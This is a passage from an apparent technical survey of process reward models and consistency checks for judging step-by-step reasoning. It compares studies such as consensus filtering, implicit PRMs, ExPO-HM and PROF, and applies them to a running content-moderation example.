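Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, criticise rollout scores after trying them at Alibaba. A completer can reach a correct answer from a wrong step, sometimes by correcting the mistake, and it can go wrong after a correct step. They distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether a step is correct, from a *value model*, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. They argue that training a PRM on rollout counts introduces the objective of a value model.

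One study trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. It produced the first two kinds by labelling the same 860,000 solutions with rollouts and with a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The third kind was human labels from PRM800K. The study then tested each PRM in two ways. In best-of-8, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and scores a point if the final answer is right. In ProcessBench, it has to find the first wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. The ProcessBench score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

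| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The differences in best-of-8 are small, and majority voting beat all three PRMs with 66.2%. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels did clearly better than the others, with less than a third of the data. The researchers attribute the reversal to best-of-8 giving full marks for a correct answer even when the reasoning is flawed, so a PRM is not penalized for accepting flawed reasoning.

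ProcessBench also contains 521 mathematical counterparts of trace B, solutions with a correct answer and at least one wrong step. Averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets, a PRM trained on the published *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Several published PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were behaving partly like ORMs.

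To address these problems, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues propose *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached correct answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to act as a judge, scored higher on ProcessBench, at 87.9.

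The filter excludes trace B if the judge is competent, because the judge marks B2 as an error and the hard rollout scores show none. The PRM then doesn't learn that B2 is good, but it doesn't learn from this trace that B2 is false either. It would have to learn that from posts where the same mistake leads to the wrong verdict, and the mathematical results suggest that some of this transfer happens. If the judge also misreads the post, neither source shows an error and the trace stays in the training set.

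In the same study, rollout labels worked best with the most lenient threshold, which counts a step as correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. That threshold doesn't work for moderation, because a completer that guesses randomly between two verdicts would pass 99.6% of steps.

### Reading step scores from an outcome model

Rollouts are expensive. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 extra completions, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting step data this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Their alternative, the *implicit PRM*, needs no rollouts. They train an ORM of a particular form and read the step scores from it. (*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same name more broadly, for any PRM that learns without step labels.)

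The ORM consists of two language models that start out identical. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed while training changes the other, $\pi_\theta$. The reward for a response *y* compares the probabilities that they give it:

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The constant β sets the scale. Training raises this reward for responses with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum. The sum up to step *t* is

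$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

To see why this sum can serve as a value, let *z* stand for everything that might follow step *t*. The full reward is $q_t$ plus the log-ratio for *z*. Divide it by β, take the exponential, and average over the endings that the reference model would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right] = e^{q_t/\beta} \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = e^{q_t/\beta}$$

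The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all possible endings, which is 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

$q_t$ is a kind of average of the final reward over possible endings, and the reward for step *t* is $q_t - q_{t-1}$. This assumes only that the reward has the log-ratio form.

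The average, $q_t$, gives extra weight to endings with high rewards. Yuan and colleagues prove that it lies between the ordinary average (the soft score) and the maximum (the hard score). They expect this to reduce errors, because soft scores are too low when the completer is weak and hard scores are too high. For B2, even the soft score is too high. Suppose a right verdict earns a reward 1 higher than a wrong one, and 75% of the reference model's endings reach the right verdict. Relative to the reward for a wrong verdict, the soft value is 0.75 and the hard value is 1. With β at 0.05, as in the experiments, $q_t$ is about 0.99.

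The derivation also can't show that a step is true, because it holds for any two language models, including an untrained pair. It only connects the step scores to the rewards the ORM gives whole responses. Trace B has the right verdict, so training raises its total reward, but the label doesn't indicate which step should account for the rise. If $\pi_\theta$ becomes twice as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write the false step B2, that step gets a score of 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035.

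Yuan and colleagues trained their models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. At selecting solutions on MATH, the implicit PRM beat their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* with a fraction of the compute. Adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels to the training brought no further gain. Other groups have had mixed results. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the implicit PRM was better than *Math-Shepherd* at locating errors (an F1 of 32.5 against 27.8) but worse at selecting solutions (49.6% against 53.8%), scoring slightly below a majority vote. Jia and colleagues were testing a rival method on different training data, so their comparison doesn't refute the original result.

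*FreePRM* (2025) uses a simpler method. It gives every step the label of the final answer, so all three steps of trace B would start with the label "correct". Many labels assigned this way are wrong, so the method adds a "buffer" probability to reduce their effect.

### Treating a trace as only as strong as its weakest step

Jia and colleagues object that rollouts score a step by what comes after it, and that the implicit PRM spreads credit evenly over the steps. They instead treat a trace as correct if and only if every step is correct. This turns the task into *multiple-instance learning*, a technique for labelled groups whose members have no labels. For example, a hospital might know that a tissue slide contains a tumour without knowing where it is.

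Here the group is the whole trace, and its members are the partial traces that end after step 1, step 2 and so on. The PRM gives each partial trace a probability $p_t$ of containing an error. Training needs a single probability $\hat{p}$ for the whole trace, to compare with the label. The obvious choice is the largest $p_t$, but when the researchers tried it, the PRM quickly turned into an ORM, with meaningful predictions only at the last step. They used a weighted average instead:

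$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Every partial trace gets some weight, and those that look wrong get more. The result is close to the maximum when α is small and close to a plain average when α is large.

Suppose the PRM correctly identifies B2 as false. Its error probabilities for the three partial traces might be 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90, since an error in one step remains in every later partial trace. With α at 1, the weights are about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41, and $\hat{p}$ is 0.75. But because the verdict is right, trace B is labelled as having no error. Training therefore lowers all three probabilities, and it lowers the two 0.90s most because they have larger weights, even though they were correct.

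Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails when flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer. They tested the method only on mathematics, where it did better than the other outcome-supervised methods they tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, and the next best scored 38.1. For selecting solutions, it averaged 55.2%, a point above the next best. Training used only final-answer labels, but they chose the value of α that worked best on one part of ProcessBench, which has step labels. A moderation team without step labels would need another way to set α.

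One of their experiments is encouraging for moderation. They reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per trace, recording whether the trace contained any error. With α at 0.2, a PRM trained on these labels located errors almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from using the verdict as a proxy for whether the trace is sound. Reviewers could instead read each trace and mark it sound or unsound, without locating the mistake. This is more work than labelling a verdict, but it takes only one judgment per trace, and trace B would get the right label.

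### Linking the steps by probability

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect steps to the answer through the rules of conditional probability. Their PRM looks for the first step that puts the trace in a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the correct answer. It estimates $h(t)$, the probability that this happens at step *t* if it has not happened earlier. The probability that all *T* steps avoid this is

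$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

The reward for each step is $\log(1 - h(t))$, so the rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. If the PRM's values of $h(t)$ for the three steps of trace B are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, then $S(T)$ is about 0.09. The reward is about −2.3 for B2 and about −0.05 for each of the other two steps.

Training would also undo this judgment. When a trace has a correct answer, training raises $S(T)$ towards 1, which means lowering the 0.90 for B2. This is consistent with the definition, because "keep" was still reachable after B2. When there are only two verdicts, few mistakes make the correct one unreachable.

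For traces with wrong answers, training also uses the position of the first wrong state. Zhang, Shan and colleagues took these positions from the *Math-Shepherd* step labels, which came from rollouts. Their method therefore needs no human step labels, but it still requires the computation for rollouts and is subject to their errors.

They tested it only on mathematics. When it chose among 128 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, it reached 56.6%, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM and 49.2% for an ORM. The gain was larger in beam search, where the PRM repeatedly selects the most promising partial solutions to extend. With 100 samples, the method reached 63.0%, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative. Because $S(T)$ is always meant to be the same kind of probability, its values were also more comparable between problems than the scores of the other reward models.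 A moderation team would need comparable scores to rank traces about different posts for human review.

### Learning without any verdict labels

Trace B misleads all these methods because its verdict label is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses no verdict labels. Its training signal comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

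For every possible position of the first error, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step in question. The score for position *j* is

$$\mathcal{S}(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two signs after step *t*. If the trace has no error, every step gets a plus sign and the first term disappears. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after B1, 0.3 after B2 and 0.5 after B3. The score for an error at B2 is then log(0.9 × 0.7), or log 0.63, and the score for no error is log(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5), or log 0.135. The method blames B2, and the correct verdict does nothing to protect it. But if the model misreads the post and gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after both B2 and B3, "no error" wins, and no outside label corrects the mistake.

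Gadetsky and colleagues found it important to score several traces together. They put the marked traces one after another so that earlier ones act as examples for later ones. But the joint score sometimes rises when every trace has its error marked at the same position, whatever the traces contain. They correct for this, then train a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint scores. The trained PRM reads one trace at a time.

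They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM's F1 scores ranged from 39.8 to 58.3. The same model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when judging one trace at a time. The PRM also chose among eight solutions about as well as one trained on the human labels (60.1% against 60.0%). The researchers note that the best supervised PRMs still locate errors more accurately.

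These tests were all in mathematics, which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's training data covered extensively. A platform's policy may contain exceptions that were not in that data, and the model could then assign a high probability to the wrong sign, plus or minus.

### Comparing steps with a reference chain

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their method outside mathematics, on DROP (reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages) and a set of open-ended medical exam questions. The answers are short free text, which a program can't reliably check by exact matching. The method needs a reference answer for each question, but no step labels or separate reward model.

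During training, the model sees both the question and the reference answer, and writes several chains of reasoning that might connect them. The method discards badly formatted chains and keeps the one that makes the reference answer most probable. This becomes the reference chain. The model also answers the question normally, and the method cuts each of these traces into steps of equal length. Each step except the last is scored by

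$$r(z_i) = \max_t \bigl[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\bigr]$$

where *q* is the question, $p_i$ is the trace up to step *i*, and $s_t$ is the reference chain from its step *t* to the end. The formula measures how much more likely the rest of the reference chain becomes when the model can see its own trace so far than when that trace is masked. The last step is scored by the probability of the reference answer. A weighted average, in which later steps count for more, then combines the scores into one reward for the whole trace. The researchers call it a Path Faithfulness Reward, but it measures closeness to a reference chain and doesn't check whether the evidence supports a step.

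The method uses this reward only when every correctly formatted trace in a GRPO group fails. If any trace succeeds, it rewards the whole group by outcome alone.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy on DROP was 70.7%, averaged over three judge models, compared with 68.4% for fine-tuning followed by ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on the medical questions was 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for the next best method. Choosing the reference chain at random lowered DROP accuracy by 4.5 points, while removing the step reward lowered it by 2.3. All runs used one random seed, so the small medical gain could be chance. The accuracy figures cover only final answers. The researchers illustrate the step scores with a case study but do not test them against human judgments.

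Two features of the method would cause problems in moderation. It selects a reference chain by how probable the chain makes the known answer, and B2 makes "keep" very probable. The method could therefore choose trace B over trace A as the standard for other traces. The step reward would also rarely apply, because all the sampled traces would rarely fail together. Zhong and colleagues sampled four traces per question. If each has a 24% chance of success, as on the medical questions, all four fail about a third of the time. If there are only two possible verdicts and each trace has an even chance of reaching the right one, all four fail only one time in sixteen.

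## Consistency as a sign of good reasoning

Most methods infer a step's score from whether it leads towards the labelled verdict. Researchers have also tried checking whether the parts of a model's output are consistent with each other, which needs fewer labels. The intuition is that when people reason well, they usually reach firm conclusions, avoid contradicting themselves and give the same answer when asked again.

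"Consistency" can refer to three relations. A trace and its verdict are consistent if the trace supports the verdict, which researchers often measure by how confident the model is in the verdict after writing the trace. Neighbouring steps are consistent if each one fits the step before it. Repeated samples are consistent if the model reaches the same verdict each time it writes a new trace for the same post. A model can show one kind of consistency without the others. If half its traces for a post support a "keep" verdict and end in it, and the other half do the same for "remove", every trace is consistent with its own verdict, but the samples disagree.

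### Measuring how settled a verdict is

Mei and colleagues wanted to give moderators explanations of who a hateful meme attacks and how, based on both its image and its line of text. Few datasets contain human-written explanations of memes, and people judge such explanations differently, so the researchers had no reliable reward model for reasoning. They used *conditional decision entropy* (CDE) as a substitute, assuming that good reasoning leads the model to a confident and correct decision, while poor reasoning leaves it uncertain.

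For a meme *x*, an explanation *e* and a decision *d*, the entropy is

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_d p(d \mid e, x)\,\log_2 p(d \mid e, x)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each decision after writing the explanation. With two possible decisions, the entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if it is evenly split. A 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29 bits and a 60/40 split has 0.97. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, so a model that is 95% sure of the wrong verdict also scores 0.29.

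To evaluate a model, the researchers sample 16 explanations for each meme in a validation set *D*, calculate the entropy after each one, and take the average:

$$\widehat{H} = \frac{1}{16\,|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\sum_{k=1}^{16} H(d \mid e_{ik}, x_i)$$

They also use the entropy as a reward in GRPO, and this step does use the verdict label. A response gets 1 for the correct format, up to 1 for accuracy, and an entropy reward that depends on whether the verdict is right.

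| Verdict | 0.1 bits or less | Between 0.1 and 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.2 | Falls from +0.2 to 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | Rises from 0 to +0.2 | +0.2 |

With two possible verdicts, the thresholds correspond to about 98.7% and 89% confidence. A correct verdict to which the model assigns 95% probability therefore scores about 0.11, and an incorrect one scores highest when the model is uncertain.

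Suppose a model writes the four rollouts from the earlier example about the bus post. It is 99% sure of its verdict after trace A, trace B and rollout 3, which overlooks the exception, but only 60% sure after rollout 4, which misapplies it. The total rewards are 2.2, 2.2, 0.95 and 1.2, and the advantages are about +0.99, +0.99, −1.21 and −0.77. Training now penalizes the confident mistake in rollout 3 more than the less confident one in rollout 4, but traces A and B still get identical advantages.

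The entropy reward can even favour trace B. Suppose one rollout gives trace A and three give trace B. The model might assign "keep" a probability of 95% after trace A, because that trace mentions a religious insult, and 99% after trace B. The rewards are then about 2.11 for trace A and 2.2 for each copy of trace B. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of −1.73 for trace A and +0.58 for each copy of trace B. A rubric with a competent judge gave the opposite signs in the same situation.

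### What the meme experiments found

The full method, ExPO-HM, has two other components. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tune the model on detailed labels and a "policy manual", a bullet-point version of the dataset's annotation guidelines. They then start reinforcement learning with detailed questions, such as which group a meme attacks, and add the choice between hateful and benign halfway through.

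They tested the method on HatefulMemes, a set of 12,000 memes from Meta, and on two other sets, MAMI, which is about misogyny, and PrideMM, which is about LGBTQ+ people. The table gives F1 scores for classifying memes as hateful or benign, all with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. RA-HMD was the best earlier system that answers without explaining.

| Method | HatefulMemes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no explanation | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
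| RA-HMD, no explanation | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| GRPO with accuracy and format rewards | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

With ordinary GRPO, models that explained their answers did slightly worse than a fine-tuned model that gave only an answer. ExPO-HM did better than both. The researchers then tested its components on HatefulMemes by adding them one at a time. GPT-4o mini assigned the judge score, from 0 to 10, by comparing each explanation with a human-written one.

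| Components | F1 | Judge score | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 74.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| With detailed questions first | 78.4 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| With the entropy reward | 81.1 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The entropy reward added 2.7 points of F1 and 0.4 points on the judge's scale. Before the researchers added this reward, average entropy had already fallen by almost four fifths and the judge score had risen. Learning the policy evidently made the model's verdicts more settled and its explanations better, which gives some support to entropy as a measure of quality.

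Mei and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.78 between entropy and judge score across 60 results from different models and training methods, with three random seeds each. Better systems therefore tend to have lower entropy, but they also tend to be more accurate. The correlation also does not show that a single model's lower-entropy explanations are better than its others, which a developer would need to know before using entropy to score individual traces.

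The comparison between right and wrong verdicts is less encouraging. The GRPO baseline had an average entropy of 0.278 when it was right and 0.226 when it was wrong, so it was slightly more confident when wrong. ExPO-HM was more confident when right, with an entropy of 0.019 for right verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. But an entropy of 0.048 means that the model was still more than 99% confident when wrong, so a moderator would get little warning of a mistake. The reward had encouraged an entropy of at least 0.5 bits for wrong verdicts.

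ExPO-HM also improved the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, from 0.287 to 0.214 (lower is better). A model that is always certain has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so much of an improvement like this can come from making fewer errors.

Human raters gave the clearest evidence about the explanations. Three people judged whether the verdict in each example followed from the explanation, and it did in 96% of cases for the GRPO baseline and 100% for ExPO-HM. They also rated how helpful the explanations were on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.6 for the baseline and 2.2 for ExPO-HM. A score of 2 means that an explanation is incomplete or partly incorrect, and that a moderator could use it only after major edits. ExPO-HM's explanations were therefore mediocre even though its verdicts always followed from them.

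Later work did better on the verdicts without an entropy reward. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in separate stages, first on background knowledge and explanations and then on verdicts. It scored 83.4, 83.1 and 80.3 on the three datasets. They used confidence more narrowly, to find memes on which the model was unsure and needed more training. Human raters gave the trained model's explanations 3.67 out of 5 for soundness, compared with 2.14 before training. The raters did not score ExPO-HM's explanations, so the results don't show which method explains memes better.

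### Whether each step fits the one before

*ContextPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that judges whether each step follows from the previous one. An ordinary PRM reads the question and every step so far, but this one reads only the question, the previous step and the current step. Its developers expected this judgment to depend less on subject knowledge and therefore to carry over from one field to another.

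The labels come from a judge model, GPT-4o mini, so the method still uses step labels, but people don't have to write them. The judge marks each step "good", "okay" (correct but redundant, or making barely any progress) or "bad". A step is bad if it contains a factual error or a misunderstanding of the problem, contradicts or doesn't follow from what came before, or is off topic. Every step after the first bad one also counts as bad. These criteria cover much more than coherence. For example, B2 does not contradict B1, but a judge that reads the post should still mark B2 bad because it contains a factual error.

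GPT-4o mini relabelled 84,098 traces from an existing dataset. It found errors in 24.7% of the traces that the original labels had marked as fully correct. In 57.0% of the traces with known errors, it placed the first error earlier than the original labels did. *ContextPRM* presents the relabelling as more precise. But a judge that is too strict would also find more errors, so the disagreement by itself doesn't show which labels are right.

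The researchers tested the PRM on 2,063 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, with 128 traces per question. They used weighted majority voting, in which traces with higher scores count for more, and gave each trace the score of its lowest-scoring step. In nine non-mathematical subjects, including law, history and philosophy, accuracy was 6.5 points higher than with an ordinary majority vote. The gain was 2.2 points for VersaPRM, an earlier PRM trained on the same traces with their original labels, and about 0.5 points for PRMs designed for mathematics.

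The new labels and the shorter input each improved on VersaPRM by only about half a point when tested separately. Most of the gain came from using both, which also lowered the mathematics score by 2.2 points. The results are good evidence that the scores help select right answers in subjects where the steps can't be checked by calculation, but they don't measure how often the PRM finds the wrong step.

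The short input also limits which inconsistencies the PRM can detect. Suppose the second step of a trace is that the author is quoting someone, and the fifth is that the insult is the author's own. No pair of neighbouring steps contains both claims, so each pair can look coherent. A related problem arises in training, where a step that comes long after an error gets the label "bad", but the PRM's input no longer includes the error that explains the label.

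Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, apply the idea on a smaller scale. Their neighbours are two beginnings of the same response, one of them a single token (a word or part of a word) longer than the other. They start from the chance that a response will turn out well. Let $v_m$ be that chance after *m* tokens, and let *P* be the probability that the model gave to the next token it wrote. Then

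$$v_m = P\,v_{m+1} + (1-P)\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average chance over the other tokens that it could have written. All these values lie between 0 and 1, so $v_m$ and $v_{m+1}$ can differ by at most $1-P$. If the next token had a probability of 0.95, adding it changes the value by 0.05 at most. If it had a probability of 0.30, the value can change by up to 0.70.

The researchers use this relation to train an outcome reward model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They give every prefix of a response the label of the whole response. An extra loss term, weighted at 0.1, penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring prefixes, most strongly where the next token was probable. This spreads the information in the label over the response without step labels.

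They tested the result on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. With 40,000 training examples and a 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 80.8% to 84.2%, so the benefit isn't confined to mathematics. But RewardBench only tests scores for whole responses. The derivation also concerns the chance of a good outcome, so it gives no reason to expect neighbouring steps to be equally true. If a model habitually makes the mistake in B2, it will give B2's words high probabilities, and the extra term will then work against the sharp drop in score that B2 should cause.

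### Whether repeated samples agree

A developer can sample several traces for one post to find out whether the verdict depends on which trace the model happened to write. Mei and colleagues suggest a version of their measure for models whose probabilities the developer can't see. The developer samples 16 complete responses, counts how many end in each verdict, and puts the proportions into the entropy formula.

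This measures something different from CDE, although the two are related:

$$H(d \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_e\bigl[H(d \mid e, x)\bigr] + I(d; e \mid x)$$

The left side is the entropy of verdicts over repeated samples. The first term on the right is the average CDE, and the second is the *mutual information* between trace and verdict, which measures how much the verdict depends on the trace. If eight traces end with certainty in "keep" and eight in "remove", the average CDE is 0 but the entropy over samples is 1 bit. A team that used only CDE would treat the post as settled, even though the disagreement between samples is a reason to send it to a person.

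Checking whether sampled traces agree filters out random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose that on 95% of posts each trace has a 90% chance of reaching the right verdict. On the other 5%, the model tends to misread the rule in the same way, so each trace has a 90% chance of being wrong. A single trace is then wrong 14% of the time. If the team accepts a verdict only when eight independent traces agree, about 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Sampling more traces will not reduce this share, because traces agree as often on the misread posts as on the others.

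Traces can also agree on the verdict but disagree on the reasons. Traces A and B both end in "keep", but the insult is religious according to A1 and not according to B2. A team that compared the claims in the traces would find this conflict, though it would still need to check the post to decide which claim is right.

*Beyond Correctness* selects training data from a group of samples with a process consistency filter, PROF, which compares each trace's step scores with its final answer. A PRM scores each step, and PROF averages the scores, with a penalty for traces that have only one step or too many. PROF removes the traces with right answers that have the lowest averages. Among traces with wrong answers, the algorithm removes those with the highest averages, although the accompanying text describes random removal from this group. The filter also balances the numbers of right and wrong answers.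 GRPO then trains on the remaining traces with a reward for the final answer alone, so the PRM's scores are used only to select traces.

Suppose the developer wants to keep two of the four bus rollouts, and a good PRM gives each sound step 0.95 and each wrong one 0.10. The averages are 0.95 for trace A, 0.67 for trace B, 0.53 for rollout 3 and 0.74 for rollout 4. The filter removes trace B, which reaches the right verdict despite a wrong step (B2), and rollout 4, which reaches the wrong verdict despite three correct steps. Trace A and rollout 3 remain, with advantages of +1 and −1. Training no longer reinforces B2 or penalises the correct steps in rollout 4.

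Averaging works less well on long traces. If trace B had ten steps and only B2 was wrong, its average would be about 0.87, much closer to trace A's.

The researchers tested PROF only on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PROF averaged 51.7% across five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for ordinary GRPO and 47.3% when they added the PRM's scores to the reward. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine correct answers that the filter had removed, and it found flawed reasoning in 30.1% of them. It noticed no flaw in the other 70%, so the filter also discards a good deal of apparently sound reasoning.

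PROF also requires an existing PRM. Its experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the mathematical PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained with consensus filtering. A moderation team would first have to build a PRM that can recognise B2 as false, which is the problem the team hoped to avoid.

### From consistency to quality

All these checks depend on the inference that because sound reasoning is usually consistent, consistent reasoning is probably sound. This inference is weaker the more often unsound reasoning is also consistent. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound, and 95% of the sound ones pass a check. If only 20% of the unsound ones pass, a trace that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. If 90% of the unsound ones pass, the chance is 51%, barely higher than the 50% before the check.

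Unsound traces are likely to pass often because traces usually state their conclusion, which also pushed the verdict probabilities in Meta's study to extremes. A model might give "keep" a probability of 60% after A3 and 99% after A4. Its entropy then falls from 0.97 bits to 0.08 because A4 announces the verdict. Entropy can also fall without an explicit announcement. One explanation that Mei and colleagues showed to their raters ended by calling a meme's language hurtful and dehumanising, which left little doubt about the verdict to come. A developer could measure entropy before the conclusion, or mask the conclusion as Welch and colleagues did.

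Habitual mistakes also pass consistency checks. A model that regularly makes the mistake in trace B will write B2 with high confidence, continue smoothly to B3, and do the same in the next sample.

A trace can also be coherent but misdescribe the case. Suppose a model writes: "The post thanks the bus driver. Thanks are not an insult. The rule covers only insults, so the verdict is 'keep'." Each step follows from the one before, and the verdict is right, but the post contains no thanks to the driver. A check that compares steps only with each other cannot detect this error, because finding it requires comparing the trace with the post.

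The table applies the checks to the three traces.

| Check | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy after the trace | Passes | Passes | Passes, with entropy near 0 |
| Coherence between neighbouring steps | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| ContextPRM's wider criteria | Passes | Fails at B2 if the checker reads the post correctly | Passes |
| Agreement between repeated verdicts | Passes if the model usually applies the exception | Passes if the model usually makes this mistake | Passes |
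| PROF with a good PRM | Kept | Removed | Kept |

Trace B fails only when the check also tests whether its steps are true. Trace C gets the best possible scores for entropy and agreement between samples because its verdict is fixed in advance.

### What reward models respond to

A trained reward model might avoid some of these weaknesses, since it reads the question as well as the solution. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much PRMs and an ORM for mathematics use the question. They changed one part of the input at a time and measured how far the score moved. By "causality" they mean the connection between a question and its solution; they did not test whether a model's steps had caused its answer.

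In the first experiment, they sampled 32 solutions per question and removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything but the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Removing the second half of the steps often changed the scores more than removing the first half. In a second experiment, they paired solutions with the wrong questions or replaced the numbers in a question with random ones. Both changes affected the scores more than removing the question did. Random numbers had the largest effect, especially on the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

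They also checked whether the reward models still ranked the 4 to 32 candidate solutions for each question in the same order. The order changed least when they removed the question and considerably more when they removed the first half of the steps.

Finally, they used the altered scores to pick one solution from several. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the two Llama reward models chose among eight from a 1-billion-parameter model.

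| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM (1.5B) | Llama ORM (8B) | Llama PRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

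When the question was removed, the three reward models still delivered between 71% and 81% of the improvement they had delivered with it. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and complete, and that they are better at ranking responses than at verifying logic. The researchers recommend training reward models on counterfactual problems so that they learn which parts of a solution depend on which facts.

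The results fit that conclusion but also allow a milder one. A mathematical solution usually repeats the important facts from the question, such as an equation or a quantity, so a reward model can often work out what the question was and check the solution against it. When given the wrong question, the Llama models chose worse solutions than a single random attempt would have given, which shows that the models do compare the question and the solution when both are present. Some of the large changes in score are desirable, because a solution to the original problem is usually wrong once the numbers in the question have changed.

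Even on the milder reading, moderation is more vulnerable to this weakness than mathematics is. The solution to an equation contains most of what a checker needs, but the words that refute trace B, "people of your religion", appear only in the post. Without the post, the step "the insult is not about religion" is as plausible as any other.

The study's experiments were all mathematical, but a moderation team could repeat them on its own checker without step labels. It could score trace B with and without the post, and see whether the score for B2 drops when the post is there. It could also pair trace A with the version in which the man on the bus posts the insult himself. This makes A2 and A3 false, although the wording of the trace and the links between its steps are the same. If the scores for those steps stay high, the checker is judging how the trace reads and ignoring the post.

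## Causal checks of whether the verdict depends on a step

A developer needs an *intervention* to tell trace C from trace A. This means changing one part of the process, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. If the developer deletes A3, the claim that the author condemns the insult, and the model switches from "keep" to "remove", the verdict depended on A3.

A developer can test whether the verdict depends on a step by changing that step while keeping the post the same. Comparing traces from different posts wouldn't establish this, because traces that mention condemnation might end in "keep" more often only because posts that openly condemn something are easy to judge. The test also needs no step labels, since the developer compares the model's new verdict with its old one.

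### Earlier tests of stated reasoning

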